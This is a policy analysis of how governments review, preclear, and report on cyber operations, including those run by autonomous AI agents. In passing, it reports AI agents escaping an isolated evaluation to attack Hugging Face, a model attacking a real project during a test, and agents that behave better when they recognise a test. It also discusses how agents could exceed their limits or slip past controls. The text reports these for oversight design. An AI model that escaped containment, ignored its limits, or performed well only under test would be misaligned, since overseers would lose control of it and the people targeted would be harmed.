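A review that gives agencies only a right to be heard is fast because an objecting agency cannot hold up the decision. But if the Secretary of Defense both proposes an operation and rules on the objections, the State Department may be heard without having much influence. Requiring the Secretary to answer each objection in writing would help a little, because an investigator could later see what the Secretary knew.

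An appeal adds a step, but only for disputes that the agencies cannot settle. If 47 out of 100 proposals met an objection and the agencies resolved two-thirds of those themselves, about 16 would reach the referee. The referee needs a deadline, a deputy for nights and holidays, and clearance to see both sides' classified information. The rules must also specify whether the operation waits during the appeal. The official who described the Pentagon's 2022 dispute procedure left this unclear.

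Under PPD-20, a dispute could go as far as the president. Canada's escalation process is shorter. If the officials in the joint working group of CSE and the foreign ministry cannot agree, the dispute goes to a more senior group, which also has one chair from each side. The two chairs can resolve a misunderstanding, but if they disagree, neither can outvote the other.

Japan uses an independent commission to review operations. Its "active cyber defence" legislation of 2025 allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, to enter the computers behind a serious attack and disable them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), by an expert witness on the bill, describes the approvals required in the version the lower house passed. The police need the commission's prior approval. The Self-Defense Forces can respond to a sophisticated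 foreign attack if the prime minister designates it a "specified incident", but they also need approval from the independent commission and from the National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police. In an emergency, both forces may act first and notify afterwards.

The full parliament passed the legislation as two acts on 16 May 2025. The commission began work on 1 April 2026, and the power to disable computers took effect on 1 October, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). The government has until November 2027 to bring into force separate powers to collect communications data, so for now it can disable an attacker's server but lacks some of the planned means of finding it. In late October, the government responded to a rise in attacks by saying it wanted to disable the computers behind them, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans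 Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*.

An independent commission has no operation of its own to defend, so it is a more credible judge than a ministry that does. But its members may know little about an ally's attitude or an informant's safety unless the agencies tell them, so the agencies still need to be consulted. Before acting against a system abroad, the police must consult the foreign minister, and the Foundation mentions no exception for emergencies. The foreign ministry will probably be consulted often, because Recorded Future reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack packets that Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses.

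The emergency exception could gradually replace the rule. The law is meant to stop attacks before they do damage, and TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior official who described it as going on the offensive. Many of the most important cases will be urgent. If the force that wants to act also decides what counts as an emergency, the commission may learn of most operations only after they happen. The commission could detect this by counting how often the exception is used. Independent approval would be working if two operations in 20 used the exception, but would have become a formality if 18 did.

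### The American programme against criminal groups

The United States adopted stricter approval rules for one kind of cyber operation in August 2026. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on 12 August, created a programme in which vetted companies help the government spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not govern Cyber Command. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, describes it as a way to give federal law enforcement more cyber tools.

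The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Each can approve operations by their own department after coordinating with the other. The directors must review every proposal, and a company cannot act without their written approval. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum does not specify whether anyone else may approve such an operation.

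The programme's procedures must include deconfliction with the State, Treasury, Defense and Justice Departments, federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. They must also include a way to settle conflicts that considers other agencies' interests. Cooper and Chertoff compare this with PPD-20's process, which Trump had abolished eight years earlier, and suggest that the government may accept slower approval to conduct more operations with private help.

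The memorandum's public text gives objecting departments no deadline and names no one to settle disputes. The missing rules may be in its classified annex or in the operating procedures, which were due by 11 October. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

Under one publicly known default, officials are to assume that a criminal group does not belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows that it does. They therefore do not have to prove before every operation that the group has no such tie. But if the CIA has such intelligence and shares it too late, or considers it too secret to share, the operation may go ahead much as if the CIA had consented, and the programme may attack a foreign state's hackers in the belief that they are ordinary criminals.

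The memorandum also requires the centre that manages the programme to use automation "wherever appropriate" to streamline its work. Software could check a target against other agencies' lists, send the proposal to the right people and remind them when their time is running out. But the directors must still review each proposal themselves, which limits how fast the programme can grow. If companies submitted 200 proposals a month and each took half an hour to read, each director would need 100 hours, well over half of a normal working month. A director with that workload would be tempted to sign after reading only a software-written summary.

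### Stopping an operation that has begun

A review before launch cannot account for what officials learn later. For example, the FBI may discover an hour into an operation that its informant is logged in to the targeted server. Letting any agency stop the operation would restore the veto at a more dangerous point, because an interrupted attack may alert the target without disabling anything. But if only the military commander can stop it, the FBI has to persuade someone whose mission would suffer.

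As a compromise, any agency with a specific warning could pause the operation for, say, 30 minutes, after which it would resume unless the referee extended the pause. The military should be able to exclude moments when stopping would do more harm than continuing, such as halfway through a change to a power plant's controls, but it should identify them in advance.

An agency will not ask for a pause unless it knows that something has changed. In Canada, NSIRA found that CSE expected the foreign ministry to report changes in foreign policy risk but had not given enough thought to telling the ministry about new risks that CSE discovered during an operation. The government accepted the recommendation that information should flow both ways and promised standard procedures. By law, the head of CSE must also notify the defence minister of any significant change in the facts behind an authorisation,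 and the minister can repeal the authorisation at any time.

The president may want to slow down cyber operations for reasons unrelated to any particular one. The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS*, written shortly before Trump replaced PPD-20, advised the president to give Cyber Command more freedom but keep a "political throttle". The White House would know what the command was doing and could slow it down or speed it up, for instance before a meeting with the Chinese president. The memo cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a warning, because the US Navy dropped depth charges to harass nuclear-armed Soviet submarines while President Kennedy was negotiating with the Soviet leader.

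A throttle preserves the speed of delegation on most days. But National Security Council staff could use it so often that they go back to approving each operation. They could avoid this by applying it to whole campaigns or countries for a fixed period, and by recording who gave the order and why.

The Cipher Brief memo also proposed that the new authority should expire, perhaps after a year, because a president would find it hard to withdraw a power that had no end date. Canada's authorisations already have such a limit. Renewal could become routine, so the memo called for the military to define success and failure beforehand. Cyber Command believed that greater freedom would raise its adversaries' costs and push them back towards international norms. The memo raised the questions of how long that would take and how anyone would recognise it. Without a definition of failure, the command could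 always claim that it was close to success and needed slightly more freedom.

Autonomous software complicates both ideas. A throttle is useless if the agent cannot receive the order, as might happen with the agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, which are meant to communicate as little as possible. An agent might also keep running after its authorisation expires, unless it has its own timer to stop it.

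The August memorandum requires a company to stop and notify the government if it discovers that it has gone beyond its approval, for example by targeting a computer in the United States, but this depends on the company noticing. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents, and recommends that operators watch them in real time and be able to restrict them or shut them down. Cooper and Chertoff warn that companies could be liable for an agent that escapes its limits, so companies have a financial reason to agree.

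### Staff who can read the proposal

An agency can have a seat, a deadline and a right of appeal, and still contribute nothing because it lacks qualified people. Suppose the State Department has only one official who understands cyber tools, and that official needs a full day to assess each proposal, or about 20 a month. If 40 arrive and silence counts as consent, about half go through without a diplomatic review, and the records show that the State Department did not object.

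A lack of expertise can also make a review superficial. In the early Canadian assessments that NSIRA examined, the foreign ministry concluded that operations complied with international law but did not explain why. The ministry told NSIRA that it had already studied the law in more detail when the ministers approved the general classes. The government later reported that the ministry's lawyers were writing a thorough assessment of each operation. Such assessments require lawyers who can follow a technical plan, and more of them as the number of operations grows.

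The United States appears to have been moving the other way. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission reported in 2025 that the government's cyber capacity had declined. Friedman argues that the second Trump administration has largely kept the policy of combining sanctions, prosecutions, diplomacy and military action but has weakened the institutions that are supposed to coordinate them. The commission's finding covers the government as a whole, so it does not show how many people at the State Department or the Treasury can still assess a military operation, though the cuts behind the decline would affect that work.

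Reviewers need more technical skill to assess operations that use AI agents. A diplomat could understand a plan to delete files from a server in Germany without knowing much about software. To assess an agent that may copy itself to other machines, the diplomat has to ask how it determines which country a machine is in, what it does in unclear cases and how often it exceeded its limits in tests. Civilian departments could borrow experts from Cyber Command to answer those questions, but they would then depend on the agency proposing the operation to tell them what could go wrong.

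## Setting limits on an autonomous system before it is used

With preclearance, the departments finish their review before an incident, so even a ten-day review does not delay the response. When an incident occurs, the operators or their software only have to check that it meets the agreed conditions.

In 2018, Jensen and Work called for "flexible response options precleared to balance equities and assess risks" as an alternative to simply giving the military faster authority. Deeks quotes their proposal and applies it to autonomous tools.

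NSPM-13 delegates the authority to decide, whereas a preclearance is a decision made in advance, so the commander only has to recognise a case that fits it. A president could combine the two by letting the Secretary of Defense use any response that the departments had precleared.

Suppose Cyber Command wants to be able to disable servers that control malware on Pentagon computers. It writes a proposal months ahead. The State Department finds out which host governments would accept such an action and which would expect a warning. The FBI and the intelligence agencies identify systems to avoid, and a referee settles disputes by a deadline. Operators then build the tool and test it against the agreed limits, and the other departments see the results before they sign. This can take weeks without slowing the eventual response.

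Setting limits in advance also makes better use of scarce reviewers. A State Department official who could otherwise spend only a day on each proposal might spend a week on one clearance that later covers 50 servers.

The drawback is that the departments have to judge an operation before most of the facts exist. Narrow limits will cover few incidents, but broad ones may allow almost anything, as they did when Canadian ministers authorised operations against a "foreign actor".

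### Who gains power from autonomy

Deeks thinks autonomous tools could move power towards the military or away from it. The armed forces build and operate the tools, and diplomats or prosecutors who lack the military's technical knowledge may be unable to tell how risky a tool is or whether it serves their policies. The people closest to an operation can also change it at the last minute. Autonomy takes away some of that control, but operators still see more of what is happening than anyone in another department.

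Before the military can use an autonomous system, its builders must decide what counts as a target and how the software should apply the law, which gives other departments a chance to take part. In a conventional conflict, as Deeks notes, military lawyers advise commanders without consulting even the Pentagon's own general counsel, and civilian lawyers from other departments have no realistic way to join in. But those civilian lawyers could attend meetings about software six months before anyone uses it. Autonomy might therefore centralise decisions that officers now make in the field.

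Deeks expects the military to resist this, and she thinks lawyers from different agencies might struggle to agree. Yet the military could use a tool with more confidence if the other departments had accepted it, and diplomats who understood the tool could explain it to allies.

Her argument needs some updating for today's agents. In 2020, she was discussing tools whose builders would make legal judgements while writing the algorithms. Many current agents run on a general-purpose commercial model and are restrained partly by instructions that an operator can rewrite in minutes. Other departments can therefore influence an agent's behaviour long after a company has trained the model, but the military can undo their changes just as late. A clearance is of little use unless it also fixes the instructions and specifies who may change them.

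ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack agent, could show whether power is shifting toward the military or toward civilian agencies. It is not publicly known whether the State Department, the FBI or the CIA helped write its requirements. The chosen company still had no contract in October 2026, so those agencies would have had time to ask for changes.

Deeks concludes that the outcome will depend partly on whether civilian agencies make the effort. She suggests lending their lawyers to technology offices and teaching officials the basics of machine learning. She also suggests rewarding people who take these unusual postings, since officials may otherwise worry that a year working with programmers will hurt their chances of promotion.

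### Standing rules of engagement

Every American combatant command has rules of engagement, which govern when and how it may use force in an area of operations. In September 2018, weeks after Trump replaced PPD-20, Borghard and Lonergan argued in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that Cyber Command should have its own standing rules. These would cover fighting an adversary during a named military operation and responding to cyber operations against the United States.

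Borghard and Lonergan, who both worked at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, thought that writing the rules would bring out concerns about escalation, civilian oversight and coordination, and record the answers. Commanders would also know which tools to develop and which people to train. Deeks adds that several agencies should write the rules together. If Cyber Command wrote them alone after hearing everyone's concerns, it could choose which to include.

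The two West Point researchers were less worried about escalation than many critics of the new policy were. They argued that cyber attacks take a long time to prepare, so a country under attack may have no suitable tool or access ready, which gives its leaders time to think. This argument was more convincing in 2018 than it is now, because AI models have since broken into a well-defended test network in about 15 hours, although the test had no active defenders. The researchers' other reasons depend less on speed. They argued that cyber attacks lack the violence of bombs, and that American strength in conventional weapons discourages adversaries from extending a conflict beyond cyberspace.

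Rules of engagement are usually too general to control software by themselves. A human operator who reads "disable servers taking part in an attack" can ask a lawyer whether a hijacked hospital computer counts, but an agent may pick an interpretation without asking. Standing rules could define which kinds of response the departments are willing to preclear, and each preclearance would supply the details.

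### What a preclearance has to fix

Deeks lists limits that a legislature could put into law, including which adversaries the military may use autonomous tools against, what effects are tolerable and whether they must be reversible. She also wants "hard stops on escalation" that the software cannot go past. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, suggested limiting the type or amount of force a system may use, requiring several layers of authorisation, and keeping AI cyber systems separate from one another. Departments could write the same limits into a preclearance without waiting for a law.

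Redfern is a hypothetical botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals direct through control servers. The departments clear an agent to disable Redfern's servers in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland for 30 days.

| Item to fix | Limit in the Redfern clearance |
|---|---|
| Adversary and targets | Servers that run Redfern's control program, but not the hijacked computers they direct |
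| Countries | Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, whose governments have agreed; an uncertain location counts as outside |
| Permitted effects | Stop the control program and block its connections; delete nothing and do not spread to other machines |
| Reversibility | Save the settings first, so that operators can restore the server within an hour |
| Protected systems | Hospitals, utilities, government systems and anything on another agency's list |
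| Confidence in attribution | Two independent technical signs that the server controls Redfern |
| Human confirmation | Required before acting on a server that also does other work |
| Stopping conditions | Any action outside the limits, ten minutes without contact, or an order from the duty officer |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or sooner if operators change the model or its instructions |
| Records | A log of every action, in a place where the agent cannot alter it |

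How strong the evidence of an attacker's identity must be depends on the response. To stop Redfern's control program, the agent needs to identify what the server does, but not who runs the gang. Retaliating against a government would require much stronger evidence of who was responsible. Deeks warns that if the military may respond autonomously only to attacks from certain states, another state could disguise an attack as coming from one of them to provoke a conflict. The departments could reduce this danger by authorizing agents to interrupt an attack but never to retaliate against the apparent attacker.

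They also have to choose which actions need a person's approval. Deeks quotes Tim McFarland's suggestion that a cyber weapon might find and identify targets by itself but need human confirmation before attacking them. The Redfern clearance is looser, since it requires confirmation only for servers with more than one use. That is reasonable if stopping the program is easy to undo, but it would be reckless if the agent had permission to wipe the machine.

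### Four servers

On the third day, the agent finds a server in Frankfurt that runs Redfern's control program and nothing else. The address is not on any agency's list. The agent saves the settings, stops the program, blocks its connections and records what it did. The process takes four minutes, and nobody has to call Berlin because German officials agreed to it weeks earlier.

The next server is in Brazil. It may be the most important in the botnet, but the clearance does not cover Brazil, so the agent reports it and leaves it alone. The duty officer can request an urgent amendment, or the FBI can ask the Brazilian police to seize the machine. Meanwhile, the gang may notice the loss in Frankfurt and move its other servers to Brazil. The departments could avoid this by requiring the agent to map the whole botnet first and disable nothing until they know whether enough of it is within the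 limits. The agent could also get the server's location wrong, because an address registered to a company in Warsaw may lead to a machine in São Paulo.

Dutch police are copying traffic from a server in Amsterdam for the FBI, with the hosting company's help. Nothing on the server reveals this, so it appears to meet every condition, and the agent will spare it only if someone has put it on the list of protected systems. If the police began on day 12, a list that the departments fixed on day 1 will not include it.

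The agent could instead check each address with a clearing office just before acting and receive only "go" or "hold" in reply. An automated check might take seconds, but it would work only if the FBI had told the office about the address and the agent had a working connection. The agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE might rarely have such a connection.

In Warsaw, the gang has hijacked a server that also runs a hospital's appointment system. If the agent detects the hospital's software, it stops and alerts the duty officer. Polish officials can then ask the hospital's staff to remove the control program. But the agent may be unable to detect the software if it is running in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the same hardware.

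The outcome then depends on what the departments allowed the agent to do. Appointments would probably continue if the agent stopped one program, but they would stop if it shut down the hardware. Making the effects reversible gives only partial protection, because operators can restore a server within an hour but a patient may already have missed an operation. The departments should therefore permit only effects they could tolerate if the agent acted on the wrong machine.

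### How many errors to expect

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, counting every scan and login, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling outside the agent's limits. We would expect about 10 breaches. If the errors are independent, the chance of no breach is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

A human team might have a higher error rate than the agent and still make fewer errors. If the team breaks the limits in 1 per cent of its actions but takes only 100 actions, it will commit about one breach. The agent commits ten times as many, even though its error rate is a tenth of the team's, because it takes 100 times as many actions. At three actions a second, it would finish all 10,000 actions in under an hour, so an officer who read hourly reports might learn of every breach in the same report.

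For an agent to have a 95 per cent chance of completing 10,000 actions without breaching its limits, its error rate would have to be about one breach in 195,000 actions. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent had reached that rate, testers would need to see about 580,000 actions in a row without a breach. They could run that many in simulated networks, but the result would apply to real networks only if the simulations included the same kinds of surprises.

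Most breaches might be harmless, such as looking at a login page in Brazil. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 actions change anything on a target. At the same error rate, we would expect about one wrongful change in every five operations of this size. A person who spent five minutes confirming each change would need about 17 hours over the 30 days. Confirming all 10,000 actions would take 833 hours, which is more than the 720 hours in the period. Human confirmation therefore makes sense for the actions that can do damage, unless the agent has to make all 200 changes within minutes of one another.

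Real errors also tend to cluster. One wrong entry in a location database could put all ten breaches in the same country, whose government might reasonably see them as a campaign against it.

### Which Pentagon rules apply

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Its requirement that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" therefore applies to a drone that selects a tank by itself, but not to a software agent that selects a server.

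The exclusion matters because the directive contains several of the protections that preclearance needs. A weapon must work within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military fields them.

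Removing the exclusion might not bring cyber agents under that senior review. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, if they follow the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. The Pentagon might argue that disabling a server fits that description. Even if the review applied, the State Department and the FBI would gain no formal role, because all three approving officials work in the Pentagon.

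The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change beyond what the original approval covered. This provision would be especially useful for AI agents. Axios reports that Cyber Command wants its operators to be able to switch between AI models, including Chinese open-source ones. If the departments cleared an agent after testing it with one model, those tests would reveal little about how it would behave with another.

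These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision schedule before. NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25. It is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, adapt commercial systems to military and intelligence work, make sure they are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

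The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update to the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon has issued the new version or whether that version covers cyber capabilities.

People had some reason to expect looser rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The journal speculated that the update might relax the standard of human judgement for non-lethal systems. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defence Secretary about the dangers of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or weakened human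 judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has proposed putting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

The public text of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, contains no rule specifically for cyber operations, though a classified annex, also due within 90 days, may contain one. The memorandum does require the government's national security AI to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and step in to correct it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an agent that reports back as little as possible and destroys itself afterwards. Operators cannot use a timer or preset targets to watch or correct the agent, though the Army could argue that these provide enough control.

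Autonomous cyber operations must still comply with the law of war and the president's delegations, and Pentagon lawyers still review them. But the public rules do not require anyone to set the limits in the Redfern table, nor do they require other departments to help set them.

### What officials say about human approval

In April 2026, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He said that existing military rules, not new ones for AI, would protect hospitals and schools. The command would know about such places before it trained a model to attack a country's networks, and would check that the model followed instructions. This should protect hospitals that planners know about, but would not help with the hidden appointment system in Warsaw.

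Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October that people remained in the loop. According to Ceder, each team of the command's agents checked in with a human team every day. Daily checks are useful for catching recurring bad behavior, but they do not amount to approving individual actions. An agent taking three actions a second could take about 260,000 between daily checks, though the command's agents may work far more slowly. Eubank did not say that the command relied on daily checks alone. The command plans to loosen the daily check-in arrangement.

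The United States and China have made an even less specific commitment. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's description also leaves unclear whether a human must approve each attack or whether officials can approve a preclearance and let software do the rest. Either government could therefore run the Redfern agent and claim that humans had been involved.

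### Whether an agent will stay within its limits

An agent can have clear limits and still break them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them isolated. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test. The institute also reported that, in replays of the test, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked.

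Neither case involved a military agent, and a military could train and restrict its agents differently. But the incidents are a good reason not to assume that a written instruction will stop an agent. A model told "Do not act outside Germany, the Netherlands and Poland" may misinterpret the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or violate it in pursuit of its goal. Eubank's report that none of the Army's agents had strayed is encouraging, but those agents were working under close human supervision, mostly on the Army's own network.

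The departments should ask which limits would still hold if the agent ignored its instructions. Engineers can run the model on a military computer and send all its traffic through a separate gateway that blocks addresses outside the approved list. They can put the command that disables a server in a separate program that runs only after a person or an independent check confirms the target. They can issue passwords that expire on day 30 and store the log where the agent cannot reach it. These controls can fail, and the gateway depends on accurate information about where servers are. But the agent would have to defeat a control to exceed its limits, rather than just ignore an instruction.

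Such controls are much weaker once an agent has copied itself onto someone else's computer. It may then reach other machines without passing through the military's gateway, and it may never receive a stop order, so the Redfern clearance forbids the agent to spread. A military that wants an agent to work independently inside a foreign network would have to give up much of this protection, so the departments should limit such an agent to targets where they could accept a serious mistake.

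They can also test the limits before signing. Testers could build a practice network that contains a Redfern server in a fourth country, one on the FBI's list and one that shares hardware with a mock hospital, without telling the agent which is which. The departments that would suffer from a mistake should help design these traps, because Cyber Command may not think of them all. An agent that recognises a test may behave better during it than on a real network, so the testers should also disable its instructions or replace them with bad ones, and see whether the gateway still stops it.

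## What legislatures are told about cyber operations, and when

The State Department, the FBI and the CIA may all help set an autonomous agent's limits, but their heads answer to the president. Congress can question the executive, but its influence depends heavily on what it learns and how soon. Federal law usually lets the Pentagon wait until a military cyber operation is over before telling Congress. But the president normally has to report a covert action before it starts, even if it would do the same thing to the same computers as a military operation.

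### What the Pentagon must report

The main reporting duties are in four sections of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Section 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, allows the Secretary of Defense, with proper authorisation, to conduct cyber operations where there is no armed conflict. It also classes clandestine military cyber operations, which the government does not intend to reveal or acknowledge, as "traditional military activity", so they do not count as covert action, which has stricter reporting rules. Congress added this wording in August 2018.

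Section 395 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to send Congress a written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The notice goes to the four defence committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. Under the current definition, which dates from January 2021, an operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

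- The armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign country, its armed forces or proxies, or a foreign terrorist organisation, and the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities with that adversary.
- It carries a medium or high level of at least one listed risk, or the Secretary decides that it should count.

The listed risks are collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, and detection when the operators meant to stay hidden. An operation also qualifies if it causes medium or high collateral damage when planners expected little. The rule covers offensive and defensive operations. It exempts covert action, and training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

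Planners already assessed most of these risks for Operation Glowing Symphony in 2016, so a notice should not take much extra work. But the statute does not define the line between low and medium risk, so a planner who rates every risk as low may keep an operation out of the 48-hour notices.

Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a cyber capability is used as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. The committees also receive the combined results of the military's legal reviews of such weapons every quarter. The section does not define a weapon. A tool that wrecks a power plant's controls would presumably qualify, but a tool that stops a program on a rented server might not.

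Section 484 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings for the defence committees on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the commander of Cyber Command and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the briefings or send representatives. Each briefing must cover the previous quarter's operations, legal issues, the readiness of the cyber force, and any new presidential directives or delegations of authority.

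### What the 48-hour rule misses

The Redfern agent would probably not trigger a notice under section 395, because its target is a criminal botnet and the section covers effects against countries and foreign terrorist organisations. The agent could disable servers in three allied countries, and unless the military had classed it as a weapon, the defence committees might not hear of the operation until the next quarterly briefing. That would be about three months later if the operation took place in early January.

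Military cyber operations could realistically target criminals. In December 2023, Congress authorised the Secretary of Defense to support other departments with cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border.

The rule has also changed, and it could now leave out operations on allies' territory. Defense Daily's *Cyber Bills Introduced In House For DoD Oversight, Offensive Operations* describes an early version, sponsored by leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, which covered sensitive operations outside areas where American forces were fighting. Deeks described a similar geographical test in 2020. The current test depends on the adversary. Under the older test, deleting ISIS files from a server in Germany could have required a notice because there was no fighting in Germany. The current test would not require one because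 the United States was openly fighting ISIS, even though the German server was the part of Glowing Symphony most likely to cause a diplomatic quarrel.

### One operation under two sets of rules

Suppose the intelligence service of a country at peace with the United States uses a dozen servers to break into the computers of American ports. On 3 March, officials approve the use of an autonomous agent to disable the servers secretly. The agent runs from 10 to 20 March. Planners rate the risk of political retaliation as medium.

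The table shows what Congress would learn if Cyber Command ran the agent and what it would learn if the president ordered the same operation as a covert action.

| Date | Cyber Command | Covert action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The Secretary approves the operation; no notice is due | The president signs a written finding |
| Before 10 March | No notice is due | The intelligence committees receive the finding |
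| By 12 March | The defence committees receive notice of the agent's first use, if it is an approved weapon | No further notice is due unless the plan changes significantly |
| By 22 March | The defence committees receive written notice of the operation | The defence committees are due no notice |
| After 31 March | The defence committees receive a quarterly briefing | The intelligence committees must hear of any significant failure, without waiting for a quarterly briefing |

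Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets the rules for covert action. A covert action is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes that covert action includes cyber capabilities. The president must first sign a finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies involved and cannot approve an action that has already happened.

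The president can narrow or delay the notice. In extraordinary circumstances, the finding may go only to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The other members of those committees receive a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give those members access to the finding or explain again why not. If there is no time to write a finding, officials must record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours. The president may also inform the committees after the action has begun, but must give reasons and do so "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define.

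Each reporting route leaves out committees with an interest in the result. If Cyber Command's autonomous agent exposed a CIA source, the loss of intelligence could trigger a notice to the defence committees, but none of the four military sections requires notice to the intelligence committees. Neither route includes the foreign affairs committees, which deal with the State Department.

The executive also has some choice over which oversight rules apply. According to a companion guide from the Congressional Research Service, the military can conduct operations that resemble covert action but classify them as traditional military activities, which Congress oversees differently. Section 394 removed much of the doubt about whether secret cyber operations belong in that category. Deeks cites press reports that Trump gave the CIA wider authority to conduct covert cyber operations with less White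 House involvement. A president therefore has a reason to prefer Cyber Command when acting before telling Congress, and the CIA when trying to avoid the defence committees.

### Permission that names the enemy

Congress has also authorised some cyber operations in advance. Section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 applies if the president and the Secretary of Defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. They may then have Cyber Command take proportionate action abroad to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. The Secretary must report each operation to the defence committees within 48 hours and include it in a quarterly report. An annual report on the scale of the attacks goes to the defence, intelligence and foreign affairs committees.

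Deeks observes that section 1642 limits the use of autonomy, perhaps unintentionally, by naming four countries. A system that strikes back at any attacker cannot rely on the section, because it may hit someone else. To qualify, a system would have to recognise attacks from the named countries. Officials could make the formal determination about a Russian campaign beforehand, but the software would still have to identify whether a particular intrusion was part of that campaign.

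Two things weaken the statute's limit to named countries. Deeks notes that the president might claim constitutional power to act without the statute. In December 2022, Congress also passed a broader provision, which lets the president authorise Cyber Command to respond to a campaign by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure. Under that provision, an agent would not need to distinguish Iran from a country that Congress had not named, but it would still need to distinguish a foreign power from an ordinary criminal gang, which defenders often cannot do during an attack.

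### The dispute over NSPM-13

Legislators can't easily judge a notice about an individual operation without knowing the rules that officials were supposed to follow. In August 2018, Trump issued NSPM-13, which delegated authority to the Secretary of Defense. Congress gained access to it only in March 2020, after a months-long dispute with the White House, according to a news report cited by Deeks. For about 19 months, a committee could have received notice of an operation without being able to check whether the Secretary had the authority to approve it.

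Deeks takes this as a warning about autonomy. If a legislature with well-staffed committees struggled to see the approval rules, it may also struggle to find out how much of an operation humans controlled. Smaller legislatures could find this even harder.

The quarterly briefings should now make such a long delay less likely, since they must cover new directives and delegations. If the administration changed NSPM-13 in 2026 without announcing it, the defence committees should have been told at the next briefing. But an official can describe a directive without providing its text, and the wording may determine whether the Secretary can approve an agent that picks its own targets.

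### Legislatures in other democracies

Several parliaments have strong powers over sending troops abroad. Germany's parliament must approve non-defensive deployments beforehand, except in an emergency. The French government must notify the National Assembly within three days of intervening abroad and ask for its approval if the intervention lasts more than four months. But as Deeks points out, these powers may not cover cyber exchanges. The German military, for example, could launch an agent from an office in Bonn without sending any soldiers abroad.

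Many democracies also have a committee that can see secret material. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) compares six such oversight bodies and scores each on its legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, ability to meet in private, freedom to publish findings, and responsibility for military AI and cyber operations.

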